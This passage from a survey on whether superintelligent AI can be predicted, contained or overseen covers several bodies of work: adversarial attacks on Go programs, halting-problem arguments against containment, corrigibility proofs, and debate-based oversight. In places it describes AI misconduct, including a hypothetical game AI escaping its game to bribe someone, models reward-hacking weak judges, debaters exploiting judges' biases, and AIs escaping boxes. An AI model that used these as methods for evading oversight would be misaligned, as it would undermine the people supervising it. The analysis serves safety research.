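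Whether this happens depends on the domain as well as the agent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, however intelligent it is at other things. Even a superintelligence would not surprise such an opponent, which is a problem for Yampolskiy's proposed rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence.

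But a computer that plays tic-tac-toe is also a physical object in a complicated world. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, such a computer uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. This far-fetched example shows that the legal moves are a complete list of the system's options only if it can't act outside the game. A system can surprise people without being smarter than they are if it searches among options they tend not to consider.

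The strong form of uncontainability means that people wouldn't recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But they wouldn't see the point of a sketch of an air conditioner, because air conditioners rely on facts about gases that nobody knew then.

Uncontainability is a problem even when people know a system's goal and expect the system to reach it. Someone in the 11th century who trusted the inventor of the air conditioner could have predicted a cool house, but not that some of the gases used for cooling would damage the ozone layer. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can be confident that a system will get the result it is aiming for, but they have little basis for predicting the side effects.

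People disagree about how common strong uncontainability would be. One argument that it would be common is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated 20th-century strategies, even though both had the same kind of brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant facts. Human psychology also seems to have many undiscovered tricks. On the other hand, people understand some domains, such as basic chemistry, well enough to be confident about what is impossible there. So a forecaster can be much surer that a superintelligence won't make gold from lead than that it won't find a new way to persuade someone.

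### What chess and Go programs show

Programs have played chess and the board game Go better than any human for years, so researchers can check how well people predict them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people to think more like AlphaZero, which learned chess purely by playing against itself. In each position, AlphaZero explores many continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for patterns in its neural network that were stronger along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept only concepts they could teach to another AI, which removed 97.6%, and then discarded 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough compared with human games.

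Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a fresh set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters could predict its next move in positions chosen to be difficult:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
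| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. This seemingly wasteful detour worked because the advanced pawn exposed Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

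The grandmasters had not foreseen such plans but could follow them afterwards, calling one a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". So chess does not look strongly uncontainable, at least for world champions, and teaching seems to make a superhuman program easier to predict. But the evidence is thin. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, and scores improved on just 8 of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The players also saw only ideas that had passed a test of teachability, and the ideas that failed might be harder for people to learn.

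A related study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025), examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. This suggests that human concepts can be least useful for understanding the layers that matter most, even in a network that isn't superhuman.

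People can also become more like the machines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is how much the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights. It began to rise after 2008, when the first strong programs were appearing. It peaked in the years after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, then settled at a higher level than before. By this measure, modern professionals play much more like the programs than their predecessors did.

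That might make the programs easier for professionals to predict, but Cerioli and colleagues did not test this, and their evidence suggests that professionals still find such positions hard. In evenly balanced games, humans make mistakes more often as the fights accumulate, while the programs still seem to make few. The professionals also had a decade to study programs that anyone could query as often as they liked.

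Predictions of who will win can also be wrong. KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human, so the Elo formula would give it a high chance of beating anyone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when planning ahead. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

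Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts have learned this trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Elo ratings can't describe this situation because they reduce a player's strength to a single number. If an amateur scores 90% against the adversary, the formula puts the amateur about 380 points above it. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo puts it about 600 points above KataGo. Together, these ratings would imply that the amateur is nearly 1,000 points stronger than KataGo and should beat it more than 99% of the time, but an amateur who doesn't know the trick would have almost no chance.

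So knowing a system's goal and general ability isn't always enough to predict the outcome. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents doesn't predict how it will do against an opponent that has searched for its weaknesses. The same result gives some hope for predicting actions, because a much weaker player can foresee a specific blunder by a superhuman program well enough to plan a whole game around it. This is consistent with Yampolskiy's proof, since the player still can't predict KataGo's good moves, but it shows that people aren't always helpless against a smarter system.

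KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with a large amount of search.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final version beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new one, trained with less than 5% of that version's computing power, won 81% of games at a lower but still superhuman search setting.
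- **A different type of neural network.** The new network fell for the same kind of attack.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring of stones, and people find these variations about equally easy to deal with. KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea. So even after people find a blind spot and try to fix it, they can't assume they know how the system will behave in a slightly different case. Later versions of KataGo may be better than the ones Tseng and colleagues tested.

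The attack on KataGo doesn't show that people could always find a superintelligence's weak spots. The attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy that never learned from its defeats. A system operating in the real world might notice the attack and adapt, and people might get only one attempt. KataGo also has one known goal and can only place stones or pass. But these restrictions should have made Go one of the easiest places to build a program without blind spots, so less restricted systems may well have more of them.

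### Are AI agents becoming more predictable?

Language models are a better guide to open-ended domains because they have neither a single fixed goal nor a short list of legal moves. The evidence on whether people can predict them is mixed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, web research and customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Its consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

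Consistency between runs was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while the models became much more capable. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. When the same agent succeeds at a task in one run and fails in the next, an observer can't predict the result just from knowing the task and the agent's goal.

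Agents would be easier to supervise if their stated confidence showed when they were likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated than older ones, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are more likely to be right about 80% of the time. But on the web research tasks, the newer models' confidence was no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check.

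Other work points in the opposite direction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that more capable models behave more coherently across settings, so an observer needs less information about each setting to predict their decisions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias (consistently making the same mistake) and variance (scattered mistakes). In an artificial test environment, variance made up a larger share of the error as models grew.

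These two findings may be compatible. Suppose an older model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, half of them at random, and a newer model gets 4 wrong, all at random. A larger share of the newer model's errors is random, but an observer who knows both models well will be surprised by 4 of its answers, compared with 10 of the older model's. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the remaining surprises are.

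Asking a model what it will do does not help much. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of their own behavior are largely generic. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (+0.35) than its own answers did (+0.24). This suggests that current models can serve as a reference class for one another, even where people no longer can. This would not work for a new system unlike its predecessors.

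### The course of a society

A society of many advanced AI systems is harder to predict than any one of them. Spectators can predict that Deep Blue will beat a novice, but if it plays an identical copy of itself, the gap in Elo ratings is zero and they can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Similarly, people may know that several rival systems are all very good at achieving their goals, but they can't infer from this which system will succeed when the goals conflict. Bostrom expected economic theory to still predict some of what competing agents do, such as how they respond to prices, but such predictions fall far short of predicting how the competition will end.

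People and AI systems will also adapt to one another. When a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty and tells every driver, the road fills up. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that this kind of adaptation limits any forecast based on past data. Machine learning finds patterns in past events, but nobody has data on what happens when a new and more capable system operates at scale among people and other systems that know it exists. Collecting that data would require releasing the system, and by then the forecast would be too late. This is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions, although forecasters might still learn something from small trials or from how societies adapted to earlier technologies.

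Even the speed of change may be impossible to forecast reliably. Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing trends. AI speeds up research, including AI research, but further progress in a field often requires more and more effort. Both trends can be exponential, so the long-run speed depends on the difference between their growth rates.

A small change in how quickly research gets harder can determine whether progress accelerates or slows down. Suppose AI increases effective research effort by 40% a year. If the effort needed for each advance grows by 35% a year, the pace of progress rises by about 4% a year and doubles in 20 years. If the effort needed grows by 45% instead, the pace falls by about 3% a year and halves in 20 years. To tell these cases apart, forecasters would have to measure both growth rates to within a few percentage points.

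Genewein and colleagues say that this difference is hard to measure early on, when a forecast would be most useful. The rates can also change, since a research breakthrough might strengthen the acceleration and the obstacles might grow as AI is used on a larger scale. If growth is exponential or faster, the range of possible futures widens so quickly that the average forecast may be of little use for decisions.

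Genewein and colleagues expect forecasting AI progress to become a substantial research field in its own right. They recommend keeping several different models of the future, tracking the most important quantities, and revising forecasts often. Some of those quantities, such as how fast the leading developers are improving their algorithms, are not fully public, so outsiders can only estimate them.

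## Do mathematical theorems rule out control?

Some writers argue that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. Their best-known argument is based on the halting problem, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved unsolvable in the 1930s.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten halts at zero, while one that keeps counting up never halts. Other programs are harder to classify. Suppose a program goes through the odd numbers in order and halts when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. It halts only if such an odd number exists. Running it for a year might not tell us whether it ever halts, because it could still halt the day after.

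Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that takes any program and any input and determines, in a finite time, whether the program will halt on that input. But for any proposed procedure, someone can write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program runs forever if the prediction is that it will halt, and halts if the prediction is that it will run forever. Either way the procedure is wrong about this program, so no procedure can be right about every program. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

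### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI. They call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act whenever it would not. That strategy needs a perfect harm-checker, a procedure that correctly decides, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They prove that no such checker exists:

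1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then, if T finishes, harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone while it is cut off, so the new program does harm if T halts on I, and otherwise does none.
4. Give the new program to the perfect harm-checker. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If it is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which no procedure can do. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

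Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A checker would then have to work for every program.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to ordinary software. T could be ten lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war. They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends the halting result to every question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, engineers write login programs that work, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it accepts only one password.

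Alfonseca and colleagues answer that this practical safety may not carry over to a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn and adapt. That may well be true, but it is a separate argument, and the theorem does not support it.

The theorem also does not rule out a checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs. Such a checker could approve only programs with a proof of safety and block the rest. No harmful program would get through, but some harmless ones would never run, so it would not count as containment under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. Its practical value would depend on how much useful work it blocked.

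Another way around the proof is to limit running time. If the computer cuts off every program after a million steps, a checker can run T on I for a million steps and see whether the harmful command comes next. This works because harm in the proof is a single labeled command. In real life, whether an email does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which simulating the program alone would not reveal, so recognizing harm is probably a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

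People can also choose which programs to build. Alfonseca and colleagues think this won't help, because existing methods can prove only very restricted programs correct, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would have to deal with epidemics and poverty. But they don't prove that a system able to do that must be impossible to check. Undecidability doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. For example, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs that nobody had been able to prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a machine-checked proof.

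The 2016 preprint called containment impossible. The 2021 version seems more cautious. It says this only of "total containment", and adds that in the best case people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Whether that is good enough depends on how small the rate is and how many actions the system takes. If a checker lets through one harmful action for every billion it checks, and a system takes a million actions a day, one harmful action will get through about every 1,000 days. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than a one-in-ten chance, although *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) holds that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

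### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that developers should build AI from parts they have already proved safe. They start from the fact that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Someone could in principle test it on every possible input, but an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has more than 10^300 possible values, which is too many to test.

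Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running a second program, a judge, on every output. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a stock reply that the judge accepts, so everything the system outputs is acceptable to the judge, however clever the network is. The proof assumes that a judge that captures what people want already exists, and they admit that writing one is the main difficulty. For actions in the real world, that judge would have to do much the same job as the harm-checker.

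The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An AI agent runs its network in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to halt after a set number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check the agent, but the agent can still do harm before it halts.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied to the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a finite system can still be far too large to check. Chess, for example, is finite, but nobody can examine all of its roughly 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that an AI that rewrites its own code may turn into a different finite system, and no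 procedure can check a property across all possible finite systems.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can tell for every program whether a safety property will survive the next change. The proof doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have its safety certified permanently. Suppose each modification adds 2 to a program's output if the output is even and replaces it with 0 if it is odd. This rule meets the theorem's conditions when the safety property is that the output is always positive. A program that starts by printing 2 will then print 4, 6, 8 and so on, so it never stops changing, but its output is provably always positive. The theorem rules out a method that works for all self-modifying programs, but developers need one only for the programs they build.

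### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Even Yampolskiy accepts that it can make a simple tic-tac-toe program completely controllable. Larger systems are harder to verify. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that in the worst cases, the running time of every known method grows extremely fast as the network gets larger.

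Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that certifying a system over unlimited inputs is at least this hard for simple networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) finds a similar barrier once systems pass a certain level of complexity. These results concern worst cases. Großmann thinks general guarantees of alignment are out of reach, but notes that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Airline scheduling is also very hard in the worst case, but airlines still produce workable schedules.

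One approach, proof-carrying code, requires the AI to attach a proof of safety to each action, and a simple program checks the proof. Checking a proof step by step takes far less ability than finding it, so the method could work even if the AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it. But as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long to check. A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. Proving that a drone will never leave a certain valley doesn't guarantee that it will act safely inside the valley, and nobody knows how to write "harms no one" as a specification.

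*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) illustrates how often current methods apply. One of its certificates concerns how sensitive a language system is to small edits in a text. The certificate is never wrong when its main condition holds, but that condition held for only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs. A system that refused every text without a certificate would refuse most of these short queries.

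### Can a machine obey every order?

Yampolskiy has another argument, which doesn't use the halting problem. He distinguishes four types of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
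- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it calculates that a workout would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control can't be complete, because someone could give the order "Disobey!" The AI would be disobeying whether it followed the order or not.

The "Disobey!" paradox shows that nothing can obey every possible order, whether it is a soldier or a superintelligence. It doesn't show that a passenger can't stop a car, because a car that did nothing on hearing "Disobey!" could still stop every time someone told it to. Designers can also avoid the paradox by limiting which orders are possible. A brake pedal, for example, has no way to receive the order "Disobey!". Yampolskiy says that this order differs from one that is merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because following it forces the system to disobey.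 That logical difference is real, but in both cases the only order that fails is one that made no sense.

Yampolskiy's argument about the trade-off between the four types is better. A system that follows orders more literally can do more damage when given a foolish or malicious order, but one that relies more on its own judgment is less under anyone's control. He concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". The trade-off exists, but people could still have a good deal of both. For example, a car could choose where to pull over and also have an emergency brake that always works.

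### Ashby's law

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. Under the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, a regulator needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter.

Suppose the wind pushes a boat 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees to the right of its course, and an autopilot can correct this only by certain fixed turns to the left. Even if it always picks the best turn, the number of different errors that can remain depends on how many turns it has:

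| Turns available (degrees) | Errors that can remain (degrees) | Number of different errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |

If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With six disturbances and two responses, for example, there are at least three different outcomes.

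A superintelligence could do so many different things that it might seem people could never have enough responses. Yampolskiy also cites a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't regulate it.

One reply is that a regulator only has to handle the differences that matter to the outcome. If the sailors don't mind being up to 2 degrees off course, two turns are enough for all six winds. Some responses also don't meet the condition the rule depends on. Cutting the power to a computer has the same result whichever of a trillion programs it was running, so one response deals with all of them. Ashby's law therefore doesn't prevent people from stopping a system, as long as the switch works and somebody knows when to use it.

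The law matters more if people want to steer a system in detail. Even then, they have plenty of possible responses, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 different 20-word instructions. But they may not know enough to pick the right one in time.

Yampolskiy also quotes a point of Ashby's that is harder to answer. A regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect, because if it prevented every error it would have nothing to react to. A thermostat, for example, has to let a room cool slightly before it turns on the heating. With AI, people can't wait for an irreversible catastrophe before they respond, so they would have to act on warning signs.

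### Recent theorems on both sides

A few recent impossibility results do depend on a gap in computing power between the system and whatever controls it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed language models, no outside filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also assumes filters with limited computing power. It further assumes that training preserves "support", meaning that training can make a bad output rarer but never impossible.

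Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, shows that when an AI can face a huge number of situations and its trainers can sample only some of them, it will inevitably "reward hack" in some of them, scoring well without doing what people wanted. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety is most at stake.

Other researchers have tried to prove that control is possible. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an AI whose objective is to press a button that shuts it down. The AI is kept in an inner box within a stronger outer box, and the button is outside the inner one. The first AI able to escape the inner box would switch itself off before anyone built one able to escape the outer box. The paper's informal theorem is that people would then never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that they always test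 a suitable weaker AI first, that this AI escapes the inner box and presses the button, and that they then immediately stop building stronger ones. Competition between developers could easily make the last assumption false.

A more detailed attempt is Nayebi (2025), *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives an AI five scores, for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and weights them so that success at the task can never make up for failing at safety. For example, if acting without approval loses the AI 200 points and the task can gain it at most 20, acting without approval always lowers its total score. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for approval, and that if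 the AI has learned the scores slightly wrong, the chance of failure is at most proportional to the error.

Nayebi's theorem for a series of decisions applies only to an AI that gives future rewards very little weight. Let γ be the value to the AI of a reward one step from now, as a fraction of the value of the same reward now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of those margins is no larger than the smallest weight, so *B* is more than four times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. An AI this short-sighted has little reason to resist shutdown anyway. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra decision, so it soon exceeds 100% unless the errors are tiny.

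Nayebi also proves that if attackers can rewrite the AI, no procedure can tell in every case whether it will ever misbehave, though checking its behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible. To show that people would benefit from a corrigible AI, Nayebi has to assume that they switch it off whenever their evidence makes that the better choice, so an AI that always waits for approval protects people only if they can judge what they are approving.

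## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

The person who approves an AI's actions may not need to be as capable as the AI. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute or two. Scalable oversight is a set of methods by which weaker judges, human or machine, supervise stronger AI systems. These methods rely on judging work being easier than doing it.

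Where the capability gap is too wide for that, overseers might form a chain. People would check a system slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trusted it, use it to check a slightly more capable one, and so on.

Both ideas can fail. Anyone can see that a sudoku with two 7s in the same row is wrong, but a patient who reads a wrong diagnosis may not notice the error. And if people mistakenly trust one system in a chain, they will rely on it to approve all the later ones.

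### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question while a weaker judge decides which answer is right. Each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge has help from a system as capable as the one being judged.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a ledger with a million entries, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks each AI for the totals of the first and second halves. Since their grand totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to split it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single entry, and the judge looks it up. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to show that a weak judge could in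 principle settle claims about computations far too large for it to do itself.

Few real disputes divide neatly into separate parts. A dishonest debater might make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't show the judge where. Even a correct answer may not make the interaction safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) distinguishes honesty about the claim under debate from the safety of the whole interaction, since an AI can mislead people through its choice of evidence without saying anything false. For example, a debater could prove that a bridge will carry the traffic but not mention that it is rusting.

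### Human judges

Debate helps only if hearing it makes the judge more likely to side with the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and members of the public as judges. The debates covered 100 questions about little-known science and technology, each with one true and one false answer. About half the judges began with a general belief that favored the false answer.

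Debate corrected some of the judges' false beliefs, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong about two times in five on questions where random guessing would be right half the time. Pooling several judges' verdicts by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

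Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the AIs had not debated, to see whether the judges had corrected a general belief or only one answer. Accuracy on that question rose from 51% to 58%. They say the benefit carried over, but the change was far from statistically significant.

A debater's style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AIs argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common weakness in human judgment, such as a liking for jargon or longer arguments, without changing the facts of the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever side was right.

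That figure probably overstates the effect of average rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also rewrote only one side at a time. If both debaters used the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out and leave the facts to decide the verdict, or the judge might become more confused.

Judges may also trust an AI because it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The participants knew only that it was correct most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became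 more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

An overseer here has to be more accurate than someone who simply accepts every answer. Someone who accepted everything GPT-4 said would score 75%. A careful judge who caught 10 of its 25 mistakes in 100 answers, but wrongly rejected 12 of the 75 correct ones, would score 73%. Beating simple acceptance gets harder as models improve. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge who catches every mistake but wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers would be right only about 98% of the time. The judge may still be worth having if a missed mistake is a disaster and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, but accuracy alone would not show that.

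Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people talking to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. This fits a simple strategy in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and they know fewer such things with each new model.

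### AI judges

Most of the judges in a chain of overseers would be AIs, and so far debate has helped AI judges less consistently than human ones. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. In its version, one AI solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. The judge's score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the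 other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the other two pairings, neither was true. Most of the benefit came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions. Rebuttals after the first round of criticism had no measurable effect.

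In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the problems by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. This supports the idea that judging can be much easier than doing, at least when a critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, though, so they regard their two conditions as a hypothesis. A wider gap may both help and hurt, since earlier work they cite suggests that larger models are better critics but produce answers that are harder to criticize.

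Judging finished answers is easier than judging a system during training, when it gets thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge set the rewards without ever seeing the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned what the judge would accept, and its rewards kept rising while it solved fewer problems correctly. When a second copy of the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

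The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

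Debate worked only after some adjustment. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The experimenters could see the problem because they had the correct answers. Limiting critics to 150 words fixed it but also stopped them from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

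### Learning from a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on answers from a weaker supervisor and test whether it outperforms the supervisor. The method doesn't try to improve the supervisor. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Elasky and colleagues cite the 2023 results as showing that weak supervision can bring out strong capabilities.

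Suppose a small model labels 10,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% of them wrong. A large model trained on those labels would also be wrong 20% of the time if it copied the small model perfectly. But the large model has already learned a lot about what positive reviews look like from its earlier training on text. If the small model's mistakes are scattered at random, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the correct one, and the large model may learn that rule and make far fewer mistakes than the small model.

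However, if the small model marks every sarcastic review as positive, its mistakes also follow a rule, which the large model can learn. Human supervisors often make systematic mistakes like this. If the people reviewing an AI's work consistently prefer confident answers, a capable AI can learn to give them confident answers. With film reviews, researchers can find out which rule the model learned by comparing its answers with labels they know to be right. They would have no such labels for tasks beyond human ability.

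### How success depends on the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and gave each language model a separate Elo rating for each role. As in chess, the difference between the two players' ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

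They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases:

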